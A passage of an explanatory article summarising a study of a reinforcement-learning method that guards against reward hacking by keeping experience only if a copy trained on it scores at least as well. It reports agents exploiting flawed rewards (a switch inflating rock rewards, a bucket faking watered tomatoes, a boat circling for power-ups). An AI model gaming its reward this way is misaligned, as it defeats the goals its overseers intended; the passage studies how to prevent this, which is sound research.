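4. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

If these scores are always within $\varepsilon$ of the true return, the method rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\varepsilon$ and never rejects one that would raise it by more than $2\varepsilon$.

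Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten training runs for each. In one grid world, diamonds are worth 1 per step and rocks −1, but a switch raises the observed reward for rocks to 10. Ordinary agents learned to exploit such flaws. In all seven tasks, agents trained with the new method ended up performing comparably, on the true reward, to agents trained directly on it. The method slowed training on the robot tasks by a factor of 1.8 to 4.2.

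They also examined whether Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy, a penalty for moving away from a trusted policy, could have done the same. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, no penalty strength favoured the right policy over both the cautious starting policy and the hacking one. In the other three grid worlds, a suitable strength existed only in some runs or some versions of the test.

The copies had to be trained for many steps. Comparing the agent before and after a single step did not reliably detect hacking, because its behaviour changed only after its value estimate had begun to favour the hack. But much of the benefit seems to come from the clean starting data. A simpler agent that learned a reward model from those data and never updated it matched agents trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The checks made a difference where that model contained errors. Without starting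 data, the method did no better than ordinary training.

The method also had accurate simulations in most tests. In one test world, a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato, and the method avoided the bucket only when its simulation tracked the real tomatoes. In larger environments, an agent would have to learn an accurate simulation itself.

An agent that judges by its present values keeps its mistakes as well as its good aims, much as scoring by Bob's initial values would keep him a conspiracy theorist. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not stop the racing boat from circling if its reward model had already learned to reward collecting power-ups. Each lap would then count as progress, so the agent would have no reason to reject it.
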